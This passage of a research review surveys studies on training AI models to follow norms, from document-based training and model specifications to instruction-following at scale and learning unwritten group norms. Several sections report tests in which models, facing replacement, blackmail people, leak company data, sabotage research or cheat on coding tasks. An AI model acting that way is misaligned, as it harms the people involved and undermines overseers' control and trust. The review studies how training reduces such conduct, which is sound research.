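Of the twelve comparisons across two values and six models, six clearly met the condition, one barely did, and five showed no significant effect. The Llama model met it for pro-American values but not for affordability. Baines and colleagues trained each version only once and did not have all the original data and scoring code, so their results may be noisier than the originals. Still, documents seem to steer what some models, but not others, learn from ambiguous examples.

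### An email agent that faces replacement

Li and colleagues also tested more serious conduct. In these tests, a model works as a company's email agent and discovers from the messages that the company may replace it. It can prevent this by causing harm, such as leaking company data or endangering an employee.

They wrote a specification about how an AI should handle such situations. It explains how fear of termination can distort judgement, and why an agent with limited knowledge should distrust the idea that the end justifies the means. It also draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The training examples were conversations of one question and one answer, with no emails to read or tools to use, so the test differed a lot from the training.

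For comparison, Li and colleagues used the first stage of deliberative alignment, an OpenAI method that trains a model to recall a written policy. In this stage, a model writes reasoning and answers with the policy in its input, and developers then remove the policy from the input and fine-tune on the reasoning and answers. The full method also uses reinforcement learning, which Li and colleagues left out.

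| Training | Harmful acts, Qwen2.5-32B | Harmful acts, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| General chat training | 68% | 54% |
| Examples with written reasoning (first stage of deliberative alignment) | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then examples | 5% | 7% |

The advantage over deliberative alignment is large for Qwen2.5 but may be small for Qwen3. When Baines and colleagues retested the published Qwen3 models, they measured 14.0% for the model trained on examples with reasoning and 10.7% for the model also trained on documents. For Qwen2.5, they measured 47.9% and 3.3%, close to the original figures.

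Documents also reduced the number of examples needed. Li and colleagues varied the number from 1,250 to 80,000, and adding documents helped at every size. Without them, Qwen2.5 needed about 40 times as many examples to do as well. Qwen3 needed about 10 times as many if the examples included reasoning, and 60 times as many if they did not. With the largest sets of examples with reasoning, though, Qwen3 did almost no harm with or without documents. A developer with plenty of good examples might gain little from adding documents, although the test can't measure any remaining difference when both versions score near zero.

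Training on documents may also let developers avoid training directly on a model's written reasoning. Many researchers read that reasoning to catch bad intentions, and they worry that training on it could make it a less reliable guide to what the model intends. On both models, documents followed by examples without reasoning did better than examples with reasoning but no documents.

### Bare rules, reasons and subrules

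Li and colleagues compared three specifications built on the same five rules. The first gave only the rules and the behaviour each required. The second added the values and motives behind each rule. The third instead added many more detailed subrules, and was about as long as the second. The researchers used the same amount of training text for all three.

Adding either subrules or reasons to the bare rules reduced harmful acts. Reasons did better than subrules at preventing the model from reinterpreting its safety rules to justify harm. Qwen2.5 did this at a rate of 20% under the bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with reasons. For Qwen3, the rates were 6%, 2% and 0%.

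The result favors reasons over subrules, but subrules can still be useful, and a specification can contain both. The same may well hold for everyday norms. One reason for keeping quiet can cover both a drill and a blender, but a model can't work out from that reason when quiet hours start in a particular building.

### Reasons can go into the examples

Kutasov and colleagues tested the effect of reasons without using documents. They worked with Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model that took a harmful action in an average of 22% of trials across three scenarios: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

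The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting similar temptations, after filtering out every example in which it gave in. This lowered the rate only to 15%. They then generated new answers with an extra instruction, such as to work openly within established rules and to admit uncertainty, and deleted the instruction before training. The assistant still resisted every temptation in these answers, but it discussed its ethical reasons more fully. Training on them lowered the rate to about 3%. The pattern was similar when the researchers cut every dataset to 8,000 examples, so the amount of data doesn't explain the difference.

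These examples closely resembled the test, so the model might have learned little beyond how to pass it. Kutasov and colleagues therefore made a different set in which the user, not the AI, has the dilemma. In one conversation, a security engineer for a power grid asks how much of the network the automatic defences should be able to affect without human approval. The assistant sets out the risks on both sides and leaves the decision to the people responsible. Training on 3 million tokens of such advice lowered the rate of harmful acts to about 1%. Examples that resembled the test took about 85 million tokens to achieve the same result.

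The advice worked only when it was good. As the last step in making the dataset, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of the constitution more closely. Without that step, the rate was 19%.

All of this training used conversations, so the drop from 15% to 3% is evidence for explaining norms, not for documents as such. It also suggests that some comparisons between documents and examples are unfair, because the documents give reasons while the examples show only the right action.

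### The same facts as documents and as chats

Kutasov and colleagues next trained a base model on documents about the constitution, then fine-tuned it on general chats. With a large set of documents and fictional stories about admirable AIs, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. This drop isn't comparable with the one from 22% to 3%, because the starting models and tests were different.

Adding about 12,000 stories to the other documents reduced blackmail and other harmful acts by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Few of the stories involved anything like blackmail, and many were about ordinary difficult conversations in which the AI sets boundaries and stays calm. A story can show why a character acts as it does by including the character's thoughts. The researchers don't know whether the emphasis on psychological health mattered, or whether any stories about kind and ethical AIs would have worked.

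To compare the two formats, Kutasov and colleagues turned each document into a chat in which the assistant gives the same information in answer to a user's question. Models trained on the documents recalled the constitution better than models trained on the chats and made fewer false claims about it, but did only slightly better on open-ended questions about values. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that models learn facts more readily from documents because they learned most of their facts that way. Chats full of unfamiliar claims might instead teach a model that the assistant makes things up on this subject. They did not test this explanation, and they measured the models' answers about the constitution, not how often the models resorted to blackmail.

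Models that scored well on recall also tended to blackmail less, which Kutasov and colleagues take as a sign that the training did more than make the models memorise text. However, the models with the best recall had usually trained on more documents, which could have separately improved recall and reduced blackmail.

The gains also lasted through reinforcement learning. The researchers further trained four versions of a small Claude model to be harmless, and the three that had already been trained on constitutional documents stayed ahead of the fourth. This was a favourable test, because the later training rewarded the same kind of conduct that the documents described.

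### OpenAI's gain did not last

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, reports a much less encouraging result. The researchers started with three copies of a model about the size of o4-mini, a small reasoning model from 2025. They trained one on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents (about 340 million tokens), another on documents about AIs behaving badly, and the third on neither set. All three then had reasoning training, which rewarded correct answers in mathematics, coding and similar subjects. OpenAI left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents.

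On multiple-choice questions like those the documents were based on, the model trained on examples of good AI conduct did best and the one trained on examples of bad conduct did worst, but the differences were small. In more realistic conversations, the two models scored about the same on most tests, and both did at least as well as the copy not trained on the documents. The model trained on bad conduct did better on a test of concern for human well-being but worse in a blackmail scenario. When the models acted as agents, for example on coding problems they could pass only by cheating, the three average scores did not differ significantly.

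OpenAI suggests that any text about AI alignment may make the subject more prominent to a model, whether the AIs in the text behave well or badly. If so, part of the gain in other studies might not depend on what the documents recommend. The cheese experiment is some evidence that this isn't the whole explanation, because the content of the documents made a difference there, at least in some models.

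OpenAI's training also differed from Anthropic's in ways that probably matter. OpenAI's documents were about AIs in general, whereas Anthropic's described how Claude itself should think and behave. OpenAI gave the model no sample conversations applying the documents' lessons, and Li and colleagues had found that documents had far less effect without them. OpenAI's reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers instead of harmless ones. OpenAI's list of things still to try includes using documents about a model's own specification, using more data and adding the documents earlier in training.

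### Gemini could name its values before it acted on them

Google DeepMind tried document training on Gemini 3 Flash, using a list of desirable traits instead of a full constitution. One training stage used documents about a Gemini with these traits, and the other used chats in which the assistant shows them. Four tests put the model in unfamiliar situations. In one, it plays a therapist whose client tries to get it to agree with a delusion. In another, an auditing model tries for five turns to make it act against one of the traits.

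The chats improved results on all four tests. The documents improved results on most of them and often added to the benefit of the chats. Examples were the more reliable method here, but they were good examples that a stronger model had written and then revised with the traits in mind.

The documents were much better at teaching the model to name its traits. The team asked open questions such as "What are three important values?" and had a grader score each point in the reply from 0 to 2 for how well it matched the list. Early versions of the document-trained model improved on this test but did not reliably show the traits in conversation, so a developer who tested only recall would have wrongly concluded that the training had worked.

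Kutasov and colleagues found a related gap in Claude. A model gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what it thinks itself, and the gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5. A model can learn a description of Claude without fully applying it to itself.

A model can also have knowledge that its answers don't show. In their tests with false norms, Arif and colleagues looked separately at the questions that Llama and Gemma had got wrong when told only the country. Erasing traces of the false norm early in processing raised the share of correct advice on these questions from about 7% to about 29%.

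Google DeepMind's team also spent many weeks on document training without good results, and the model often lost general abilities. Some chats in their fine-tuning data taught it to ask for clarification when a request was vague, and it began asking for clarification of "What is 1+1?" Each example was reasonable, but there were so many that the model learned to ask every time. Similarly, a model trained on thousands of stories about guests taking off their shoes could start mentioning shoes in every reply about a visit. The team's best document explained how to balance the traits and when not to follow them. They suspect this helped but did not test it separately.

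| Study | What the documents described | Training after the documents | Effect on conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | A specification and its reasons | Conversations that follow the specification | Large drop in harmful acts |
| Kutasov and colleagues | Claude's constitution, plus stories about good AIs | General chats; in some runs, reinforcement learning for harmlessness | Large drop in blackmail |
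| OpenAI | AIs in general making good choices | Reasoning training without safety training | Small gain on similar questions, none on agent tasks |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini's desired traits | Chats that show the traits | Gain on most tests |

### A few contrary examples can undo the documents

Baines and colleagues tested how firmly documents instill a norm, using an invented world where an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. A charter tells the clerk how to choose among qualified crews, for example by giving priority to the crew with the fewest voyages that year. The charter never mentions price, so a clerk that follows it will often pass over the cheapest crew.

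The researchers trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of text about the charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the charter's choice was also the cheapest. When the two choices later differed, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. They repeated the fine-tuning but replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with cases in which the clerk violated the charter by picking the cheapest crew. After this, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time.

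This result is less surprising given that the other 98% of the examples fitted both motives. Only the 164 replacements showed which motive the clerk should follow, and they all pointed to price. But a developer could easily miss a few hundred bad examples in real training data. The damage also did not show in ordinary conversation. The two models knew the charter about equally well and were about equally likely to say they preferred following rules to making a profit.

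Documents gave more protection in the email agent tests. When Baines and colleagues made 2% of Qwen2.5's examples contradict the specification, the rate of harmful acts rose from 6% to 31% in the model trained on documents, compared with 65% in a model trained without them. When 20% of the examples contradicted the specification, the model trained on documents was as harmful as it had been before any of this training. Qwen3 reached that point only at 80%.

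Developers also hope that documents will teach norms that no example demonstrates. The charter has seven clauses that can decide a choice, and in another experiment the fine-tuning examples covered only five. On the other two, the documents raised GLM-4.5-Air's compliance from 19% to 53% and Gemma 3 27B's from 26% to 37%. Many of the documents contained worked cases, in which a clerk applies a clause to particular crews. When the researchers replaced the worked cases for those two clauses with general descriptions, the gain shrank in both models. So part of what documents teach may come from the examples they contain.

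In a second invented setting, a programming language called Python 4, fine-tuning on demonstrations of half the rules made models less likely to use the other half. The largest model used the undemonstrated rules about 75% of the time before fine-tuning and about 50% afterwards.

The effect also depended on the type of later training. With another Gemma model, the charter documents raised compliance by 34 points when followed by fine-tuning on examples, but by only 8 points when followed by reinforcement learning. A version that reasoned before choosing sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then picked the cheapest crew anyway. Baines and colleagues can't tell whether the model had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

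These experiments use artificial worlds, mostly with one training run per condition. Baines and colleagues also expect that leading developers have better methods than the public ones used in the experiments. The results still suggest that a developer should check whether a model has learned a norm by watching what it does when following the norm has a downside.

### Everyday and cultural norms

Training on documents could work differently for table manners than for an AI's duty not to blackmail anyone. Developers write a single specification for a model, but table manners vary by country, so the model has to learn which norms apply in which country.

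*From Surveys to Narratives* comes closer to this problem. In it, Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained three small models on material about ten cultures, with separate add-on weights for each culture. They compared training on answers from the World Values Survey, on Wikipedia articles, and on the norms and example situations in NormAd. The models then had to judge whether texts from each culture were offensive.

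The researchers also measured whether training on a culture helped most with that same culture. If Mⱼᵢ is the score on culture i's test of a model trained on culture j, and there are n cultures, their measure is

D = (1/n) Σ Mᵢᵢ / maxⱼ Mⱼᵢ

D equals 1 if the Korean version does best on the Korean test, the Greek version does best on the Greek test, and so on. The table gives the F1 score for spotting offensive texts, followed by D.

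| Training material | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey answers | 29.6 / 0.76 | 39.2 / 0.81 | 48.1 / 0.92 |
| Wikipedia | 35.4 / 0.81 | 36.7 / 0.83 | 44.2 / 0.89 |
| NormAd | 38.4 / 0.85 | 37.1 / 0.79 | 48.3 / 0.91 |
| Survey and NormAd | 40.9 / 0.89 | 40.0 / 0.83 | 47.7 / 0.94 |
| All three | 38.2 / 0.76 | 37.9 / 0.73 | 44.1 / 0.86 |

Adding NormAd to the survey raised D for every model but substantially raised the F1 score only for Llama. Adding Wikipedia as well made both measures worse for all three models. Adilazuarda and colleagues conclude that narrative material consistently makes the models more culturally distinct, but their figures support this only for NormAd combined with the survey.

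The experiment can't show whether training on documents works better than training on examples, because the three sources differ in content as well as form. Spotting an insult is also a different skill from knowing how to behave at dinner. The training had side effects too. Gemma scored 45 on a test of general knowledge after training on the survey but only 8 after training on Wikipedia or NormAd alone, probably because the model had become worse at following instructions.

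Other work on social subjects offers only indirect evidence. *Reasoning Shapes Alignment* (2025) reports that putting cultural norms in the input of one small reasoning model worked less well than two kinds of fine-tuning, and attributes this to the model's limited reasoning ability. *Social Priors* (2026) uses documents to train a model's beliefs about its users, and finds that these descriptions affect how far the model trusts and cooperates with others. This is evidence that documents can change social behaviour, but it concerns beliefs about what users are like rather than norms about how to treat them.

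### Editing a single judgement

If a custom changes after a model has been trained on documents that explain it, a developer could try knowledge editing, which rewrites a single association in the model's weights. *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) tested this method on moral judgements, including 100 everyday situations from Social Chemistry 101.

They treat a judgement as a triple (s, r, o), where s is the behaviour, r is the relation "is morally judged as" and o is the verdict. An edit replaces o with a new verdict o*. For the blender, it might change "fine" to "rude". If f is the original model and f* the edited one, a clean edit also satisfies

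f*(x) = f(x)

for every input x that has nothing to do with the edit.

In small open models, methods that changed the weights were very effective at changing the chosen verdict, but a single edit could also raise or lower a model's accuracy on other moral questions, depending on the direction of the edit. Huang and colleagues think people could use this effect to improve a model's general conduct or to corrupt it. For a developer who wants to update only one custom, it is an unwanted side effect.

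Such an edit also changes a verdict without supplying the norm behind it. A model that now classifies the blender as rude may still judge a drill at the same hour acceptable. *CrossCult-KIBench* (2026), a test of adding cultural knowledge to models that read images and text, points out that standard editing mainly replaces facts a model already holds, whereas a model that lacks a culture's norm needs a new response that applies only in that culture.

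## Can models follow hundreds of norms at once?

Most of the experiments so far gave a model between one and ten norms. SNIC supplied nine, and IREA passed on at most ten rules from a fairly small store. An etiquette guide or a model specification can contain hundreds. A list that long takes up more of the input, includes more norms that are irrelevant or contradict each other, and gives the model more chances to make a mistake.

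### How small errors add up

Suppose that n norms apply to an answer and a model follows each of them with probability p. If its errors are independent, the probability that it follows all of them is

P(all) = pⁿ

If a model follows each norm 99% of the time and its failures are independent, it would follow all of ten norms in about 90% of its answers (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90), but all of a hundred in only about 37% (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). To follow all hundred in 90% of its answers, it would have to be about 99.9% reliable on each.

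Errors may not be independent, though. A model that mistakes a funeral for a party will break many norms in the same answer. If all its errors fell in the same 1% of answers, it would follow all hundred norms in the other 99%. If no two errors fell in the same answer, every answer would break exactly one norm, and none would be fully compliant. A rate of 99% per norm is therefore compatible with any overall rate from 0% to 99%.

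The formula counts only norms that the answer could break. A reply about smoothies can't violate the norms for condolence notes, so following a hundred norms in the input is easier when only some of them apply than when one answer must satisfy them all. Most of the tests below make every instruction apply to the same answer, so they are more demanding than everyday life in that respect.

### From 500 keywords to 5,000

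*How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFScale, the best-known test of this. The model has to write a business report that includes every word on a list, such as "customer" and "revenue", and software counts how many appear. When the list had 500 words, the best of 20 models included only 68% of them.

*Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reports that the models declined in different ways as the word list grew. OpenAI's o3 was almost flawless up to a certain number of words and then got worse quickly, while GPT-4.1 declined steadily. With lists of 150 to 200 words, models missed words near the end noticeably more often than those near the beginning.

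These results are out of date. In May 2026, Arize, a company that sells monitoring software for AI, repeated the test in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*. Three of the original models did about as well as before, but newer ones included all 500 words, so Arize made the list longer. GPT-5.5 included 99% of the words at almost every length up to 5,000, though at 5,000 words a 1% miss rate still means about 50 missing words. Claude Opus 4.7 included about half of a 5,000-word list, and DeepSeek V4 Pro included just over half of a 2,000-word list.

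At these lengths, the models did more than miss words. Gemini 3.1 Pro did very well up to 5,000 words, but beyond that it often used up its output allowance on reasoning and wrote little or no report. Claude's safety filter blocked some requests, apparently because long lists happened to combine words such as "anthrax" and "cyanide".

### Harder rules lower the limit

Including a given word is one of the easiest instructions to follow. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tested fifteen models on 36 harder types of rule that software can still check, such as writing exactly three paragraphs or making each sentence longer than the last. Each model received between one and twelve rules at a time, in combinations that were possible to satisfy. GPT-5.5 followed all its rules at least half the time only when it had six or fewer. For twelve of the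 models, the success rate fell below half by the time they had three rules.

So a model that can include thousands of keywords may fail to follow seven harder rules, and the number of instructions it can follow of one kind is a poor guide to the number it can follow of another.

Vasileva also checked whether the errors were independent, using a correlation that is 0 when two failures are unrelated and 1 when they always occur together. The average was only 0.067. The higher correlations were mostly between rules that depend on the same feature of the answer. For example, writing the wrong number of sentences breaks both a rule that sets the number and a rule about what the sentences' first letters spell.

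This supports multiplying the rates for a single model, but not multiplying averages across models. With eight rules, the models followed each rule 41% of the time on average and all eight 5.7% of the time, but multiplying the average would predict less than 0.1% (0.41⁸). Most of the difference is probably because the average mixes strong models, which often follow all eight rules, with weak ones that almost never do.

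Models also follow each rule less reliably as the list grows. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, asked five models for a short essay that followed 10 to 160 rules. Five rules covered things like length and the closing sentence, and the rest required or banned particular words. The table shows how often an essay followed every rule.

| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
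| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% |

If errors are independent, Claude Sonnet 5's result with ten rules implies that it followed each rule about 99.4% of the time. At that rate, it would have followed all 40 rules in 77% of its essays. It did so in 23.8%, which implies a rate of about 96.5% per rule. Part of the drop may come from the task itself, since fitting more required words into a short essay is harder.

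As a list of rules grows, compliance falls more for some rules than for others. In Vasileva's test, it fell fastest for rules that a model must keep track of throughout an answer, such as word counts, and hardly fell for a ban on one word. Models given a long list might likewise follow a norm against mentioning what a gift cost more reliably than a norm of staying formal throughout a conversation, though nobody has tested this.

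### Rules for one section and rules for the whole text

Models follow instructions much better when each one applies to a specific section rather than the whole document. *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) tested models on writing documents with up to 80 instructions, each attached to a section. For example, one section might have to be in German and explain the origins of a tournament. GPT-5.5 scored 0.96 out of 1 on average, and 0.91 on long documents with the most instructions. Its score fell to 0.71 when the instructions applied to the whole document, even though there were far fewer of them. Claude Fable 5's score fell from 0.88 to 0.65.

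This is a reason to label each norm with the setting where it applies, as NormBank does. But the prompts in LIFT name the section for each instruction, while an assistant with a list of social norms has to work out that the user is a guest, or in mourning, before it can tell which norms apply.

### When instructions clash

The tests above mostly avoid contradictory instructions, but *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (Anand and Chattaraj, 2026) combined up to 20 instructions at random and left the contradictions in. With one instruction, three models complied about 96% of the time. With 20, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed 60% of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash 43% and GPT-5-mini 20%.

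Some of these failures were unavoidable because 15 of the 231 possible pairs of instructions were impossible to satisfy together. For example, answering in JSON, a data format, is incompatible with nine other instructions, such as adding a heading. Models failed about a tenth of the remaining pairs significantly more often than their results on the separate instructions predicted. Vasileva's finding that errors are nearly independent may not carry over to a norm collection, where contradictions are common. A collection may include one norm that guests should finish their food and another, for Egypt, that they should leave a little on the plate.

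Anand and Chattaraj also had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite each list to group related instructions, merge overlapping ones and state which should take priority in a conflict. Across lists of 8 to 20 instructions, the rewrites raised compliance by 11 points for GPT-5-mini and 3.3 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but made no reliable difference for Claude Sonnet 4.6. NORMCRAFT's generator likewise helped small responder models most.

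Vasileva found that asking a model to plan its answer did not increase the number of rules it could follow. Letting it correct its answer, or taking the best of five attempts, raised the limit by only one or two rules.

### Social norms are harder than keywords

A model has to notice that a social norm applies, interpret it and balance it against the task, whereas a keyword instruction always applies, has one meaning and leaves no doubt about whether the model complied. In NormAct, frontier models followed a single, exactly stated norm in only 63.8% of trials. If five such norms applied at once and the errors were independent, the models would follow all five about 11% of the time.

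A model may also have to follow a norm throughout a long conversation. In SEQUOR, a test Kutomanov describes, compliance with a single instruction, such as one about style, fell by more than 11% over 50 turns, and compliance with several instructions at once fell by more than 38%.

Tests of norms usually use another model as the judge, and these judges can pass too many answers when there is a lot to check. Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025), in *When Instructions Multiply*, gave models ten instructions that software could verify. The software passed 21.3% of the answers on all ten, while GPT-4o, acting as the judge, passed 65.7%. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer judges may well be more accurate.

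### Compliance with a whole specification

Of the documents developers already use, model specifications are the closest to a large set of norms. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes how OpenAI tests whether models follow its Model Spec. Researchers used models to help write 596 short conversations that test 225 clauses, and at least one researcher reviewed each. In one conversation, a developer tells the assistant to reply only with a single haiku, and a user asks for three to choose from. The grader is given a short rubric, under which anything except a single haiku breaks the rule.

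The grader is GPT-5 Thinking, which receives the Model Spec, the rubric, the conversation and the model's answer. It scores the answer five times on a scale of 1 to 7, and a median of 6 or 7 counts as compliant.

| Model | Compliant answers |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

Each conversation focuses on one clause, so these figures resemble p in the formula, not the probability of complying with all 225 clauses. The two-point gap between GPT-5 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Thinking is about 12 conversations, too few to show that the newer model is worse. GPT-5 Thinking also graded its own answers and may have favoured them. The conversations are simple and everyday, without tricks or agent tasks. A trivial clause counts as much as a serious one. Guo and Wolfe advise readers not to take the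 absolute scores too seriously.

*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) ran an outside test of older models. GPT-4.1 wrote 20 prompts for each statement in three companies' published guidelines, and each company's own model judged its answers. Anthropic scored about 82%, OpenAI 76% and Google 64%. Some failures came from the guidelines' wording. One OpenAI clause tells the assistant to try to prevent imminent harm, but also to give only generic advice with a disclaimer. The judges marked answers as violations for explaining how to perform CPR, even though doing so could save the person's life.

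Another group of researchers split Claude's roughly 30,000-word constitution into 205 rules. Semafor's *Anthropic's AI 'constitution' shows early promise in regulating models' behavior, researchers say* (2026) reports that newer models trained on the constitution were much less likely to break the rules than older models, though they still occasionally used fabricated data. Some of the rules also conflicted. For example, an AI that an operator tells to lie has to break either the rules on honesty or those on following instructions. The article doesn't give violation rates or the grading method, so it doesn't show how large the improvement was.

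Splitting the constitution into rules also changes what it requires. Anthropic wants Claude to apply broad principles instead of following specific rules mechanically. A sensible compromise between two principles could therefore count as a violation on a checklist.

Anthropic's own test, included in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, looks for behaviour specific to the constitution. As *Constitutional Adherence* explains, another model studies 40 areas of the document and invents situations in which following it would mean acting differently from a typical well-behaved model. The test scores the conversations from −3 to +3 on 15 dimensions. General good behaviour would not be enough for a good score, so a good score is better evidence that Claude learned this particular constitution.

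Neither OpenAI's test nor the 205-rule audit shows how much any one training method contributed, such as training on documents about the specification. Newer models also tend to differ from older ones in size, data and reasoning training. OpenAI has changed the Model Spec since it trained its older models, so GPT-4o may be tested on clauses that did not exist when it was trained. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026) adds that the version used to train a given model is unknown. To isolate one method, developers would have to train two copies of a model that differ only in that method, as Li and colleagues did on a smaller scale, and give both the same test.

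### Time and input length

If a developer put Claude's constitution in the input, it would add about 40,000 tokens to every request, at roughly 750 words per thousand tokens. Training the constitution into the weights avoids these extra tokens. If each rule takes about ten tokens, the 292,000 rules in the norm collection Social Chemistry 101 would need around 3 million, three times the largest input that any model in Eliav's tests accepts.

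A text can fit in the input and still be too long for the model to use reliably. Eliav tested this with questions about an invented encyclopedia. All five models answered at least 98% of the questions correctly at lengths up to 64,000 tokens. At 128,000 tokens, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 38% correctly when the encyclopedia was in plain text and at least 82% in the other formats. At 512,000, Claude Sonnet 5 scored between 67% and 87%, depending on the format. The constitution is short enough for a model to find a given passage in it.

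Formatting also adds length. The same facts took 22% more tokens as prose than as plain text, 26% more with headings and bullet points, and 37% more as tables. In most of the models, format had little effect on compliance with instructions, so plain text is usually the efficient choice.

Retrieval keeps the input short but adds a step to each request. IREA, for example, used many times more tokens to rewrite each story than to supply the ten rules that followed. Anand and Chattaraj's rewriting needs only one extra call per list, because the developer can reuse the result for every later request. Taking the best of five attempts requires generating five answers for each request.

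Very long lists of instructions are also expensive to follow, because longer lists lead to longer answers. In Arize's experiment, a report cost about 41 cents on average with GPT-5.5 and 1.4 cents with GPT-4.1, but the models were priced differently and GPT-4.1 received no more than 500 words.

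## What if norms are unwritten, changing or in dispute?

The methods described so far rely on a person or a model to state the norm, which is difficult when nobody has written it down, when it changes faster than anyone updates the list of norms, or when people in the same group disagree about it. In *Alignment is social*, the legal scholar and economist Hadfield (2025) argues that static documents such as constitutions are therefore not enough. Hadfield thinks people in a group coordinate on shared judgements of what is acceptable, and that an AI system has to follow those judgements as they change.

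### The objection to lists

*Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026), which Hadfield co-wrote, sets out the argument in more detail. Norms cover almost everything people do, since a permission like "you may read what you like" is as much a norm as a ban on blasphemous books. They vary from group to group, can change within a few meetings, and are often arbitrary, like dress codes. People often enforce a norm without saying which one it is, by going quiet or no longer inviting the offender.

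Wynn and colleagues conclude that AI systems need normative competence, the ability to work out from interaction alone which norms a group enforces and then follow them. Hadfield and Dylan Hadfield-Menell made an early version of this argument in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018). They compared an AI's instructions to a contract, which never covers every situation. People fill the gaps partly by predicting what their community would punish, and they argued that AI systems must learn to do the same.

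The objection matters most for a particular office, family or online forum, whose habits aren't in any guidebook, and less for widely known etiquette, which strong models have often learned already.

### A debate with a hidden rule

Wynn and colleagues tested normative competence with 48 invented norms, such as including a lightning-bolt emoji, writing exactly three paragraphs, or saying "plok" instead of "therefore". A newcomer, the small model Gemma 3 4B, answers difficult multiple-choice questions alongside two agents that already follow the norm. The newcomer can improve its answers by reading theirs, but they share their reasoning only if the newcomer's last message followed the norm. Otherwise they reply "No response." There are 50 questions with three rounds each. The newcomer mostly watches at first and mostly takes part later.

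When the newcomer had only a record of its last ten debates, its accuracy stayed below 30%, well short of what it reached when the others shared their reasoning unconditionally. Using Claude Sonnet instead of the small model barely helped it follow the norms.

The researchers then added a component that edits the newcomer's message before the others see it. They tried four designs:

- Direct Edit receives transcripts of the other agents' conversations and makes the message consistent with them, without stating a rule.
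- Infer + Edit writes the rule down in a sentence or two, then edits the message to fit.
- The Contrastive design compares the other agents' messages with newcomer messages that they refused to answer.
- The Theory of Mind design keeps notes on what each agent seems to think the norm is, and revises its own guess after each debate.

Direct Edit did best, following the norm 61.4% of the time on average. Infer + Edit depended heavily on the model, following the norm 63.3% of the time with Gemma 4 31B, but only 11.9% with GPT-5 nano and 5.9% with Qwen3 8B. The weaker models probably wrote down the wrong rule and then applied it.

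Across designs, agents followed norms about inserting a symbol or phrase 60.8% of the time, but followed norms that required an exact count only 17.2% of the time. Some differences had no obvious cause. With Qwen3 8B, Direct Edit learned to open messages with the made-up word "gramblix" 62.0% of the time, but with "zorbax" only 1.6% of the time.

Wynn and colleagues take the failure of memory alone as evidence that models need a dedicated component for norms. However, the published prompts also told the added components to look for a norm or to match the others' style. The newcomer's own instructions encouraged it to find ways to restart a stalled discussion, but never mentioned a hidden norm. A similar one-line hint greatly helped some models in LoSoNA's group chats, so the hint may account for part of the gain here. A fairer baseline would give the newcomer both the memory and the hint.

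### Copying habits along with the norm

In a second experiment, individual agents also had habits that nobody enforced, such as writing in lower case. The newcomer tended to copy these as well, and the combinations of design and model that followed the norm best also copied the most. In one case the norm was to include a lightning bolt, but the component's written rule also required a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish". The Contrastive and Theory of Mind designs, which give more weight to refusals, copied somewhat less.

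Copying everything is a reasonable strategy when it has no downside, because the newcomer still gets its answers. Wynn and colleagues therefore added a downside by limiting messages to 200 words and giving the other agents long-winded habits, such as opening with a sonnet. The newcomer and its added component were both told about the limit, but accuracy and norm-following still fell steeply for nearly every design and model. With Gemma 4 31B, both fell by more than half. Children, by contrast, copy fewer pointless actions when copying has a downside, according to research the paper cites.

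This is good evidence that the agents had trouble telling a norm from a habit, with two reservations. Direct Edit was instructed to match the patterns in the transcripts, so copying a habit was consistent with its instructions. The researchers' main evidence that the copying continued is the fall in performance, which the longer and more cluttered transcripts could also have caused.

*NormGym*, another study Hadfield worked on, found less confusion. It took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had learned perfectly and gave all the other agents an extra, unenforced behaviour. The model still scored 100% on six of the eight and never mistook the extra behaviour for the norm. But it had already mastered these norms, and the simulation immediately marks each violation with a red X, which is much clearer than "No response."

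Even with such clear signals, the models learned little from watching others. Their guesses about the norm improved most after their own violations, less after other agents' violations, and hardly at all after seeing others comply. GPT-5.6 Sol once inferred that agents must keep their distance from members of other groups. It then saw 173 unpunished moves that contradicted this, but revised its guess only when it was punished itself. Most people who tried the task reported relying on watching others, either alone or in combination with their own experience. Fine-tuning a small model raised its success on new norms from 0% to 13.7%, but the model still learned almost nothing from other agents' behaviour.

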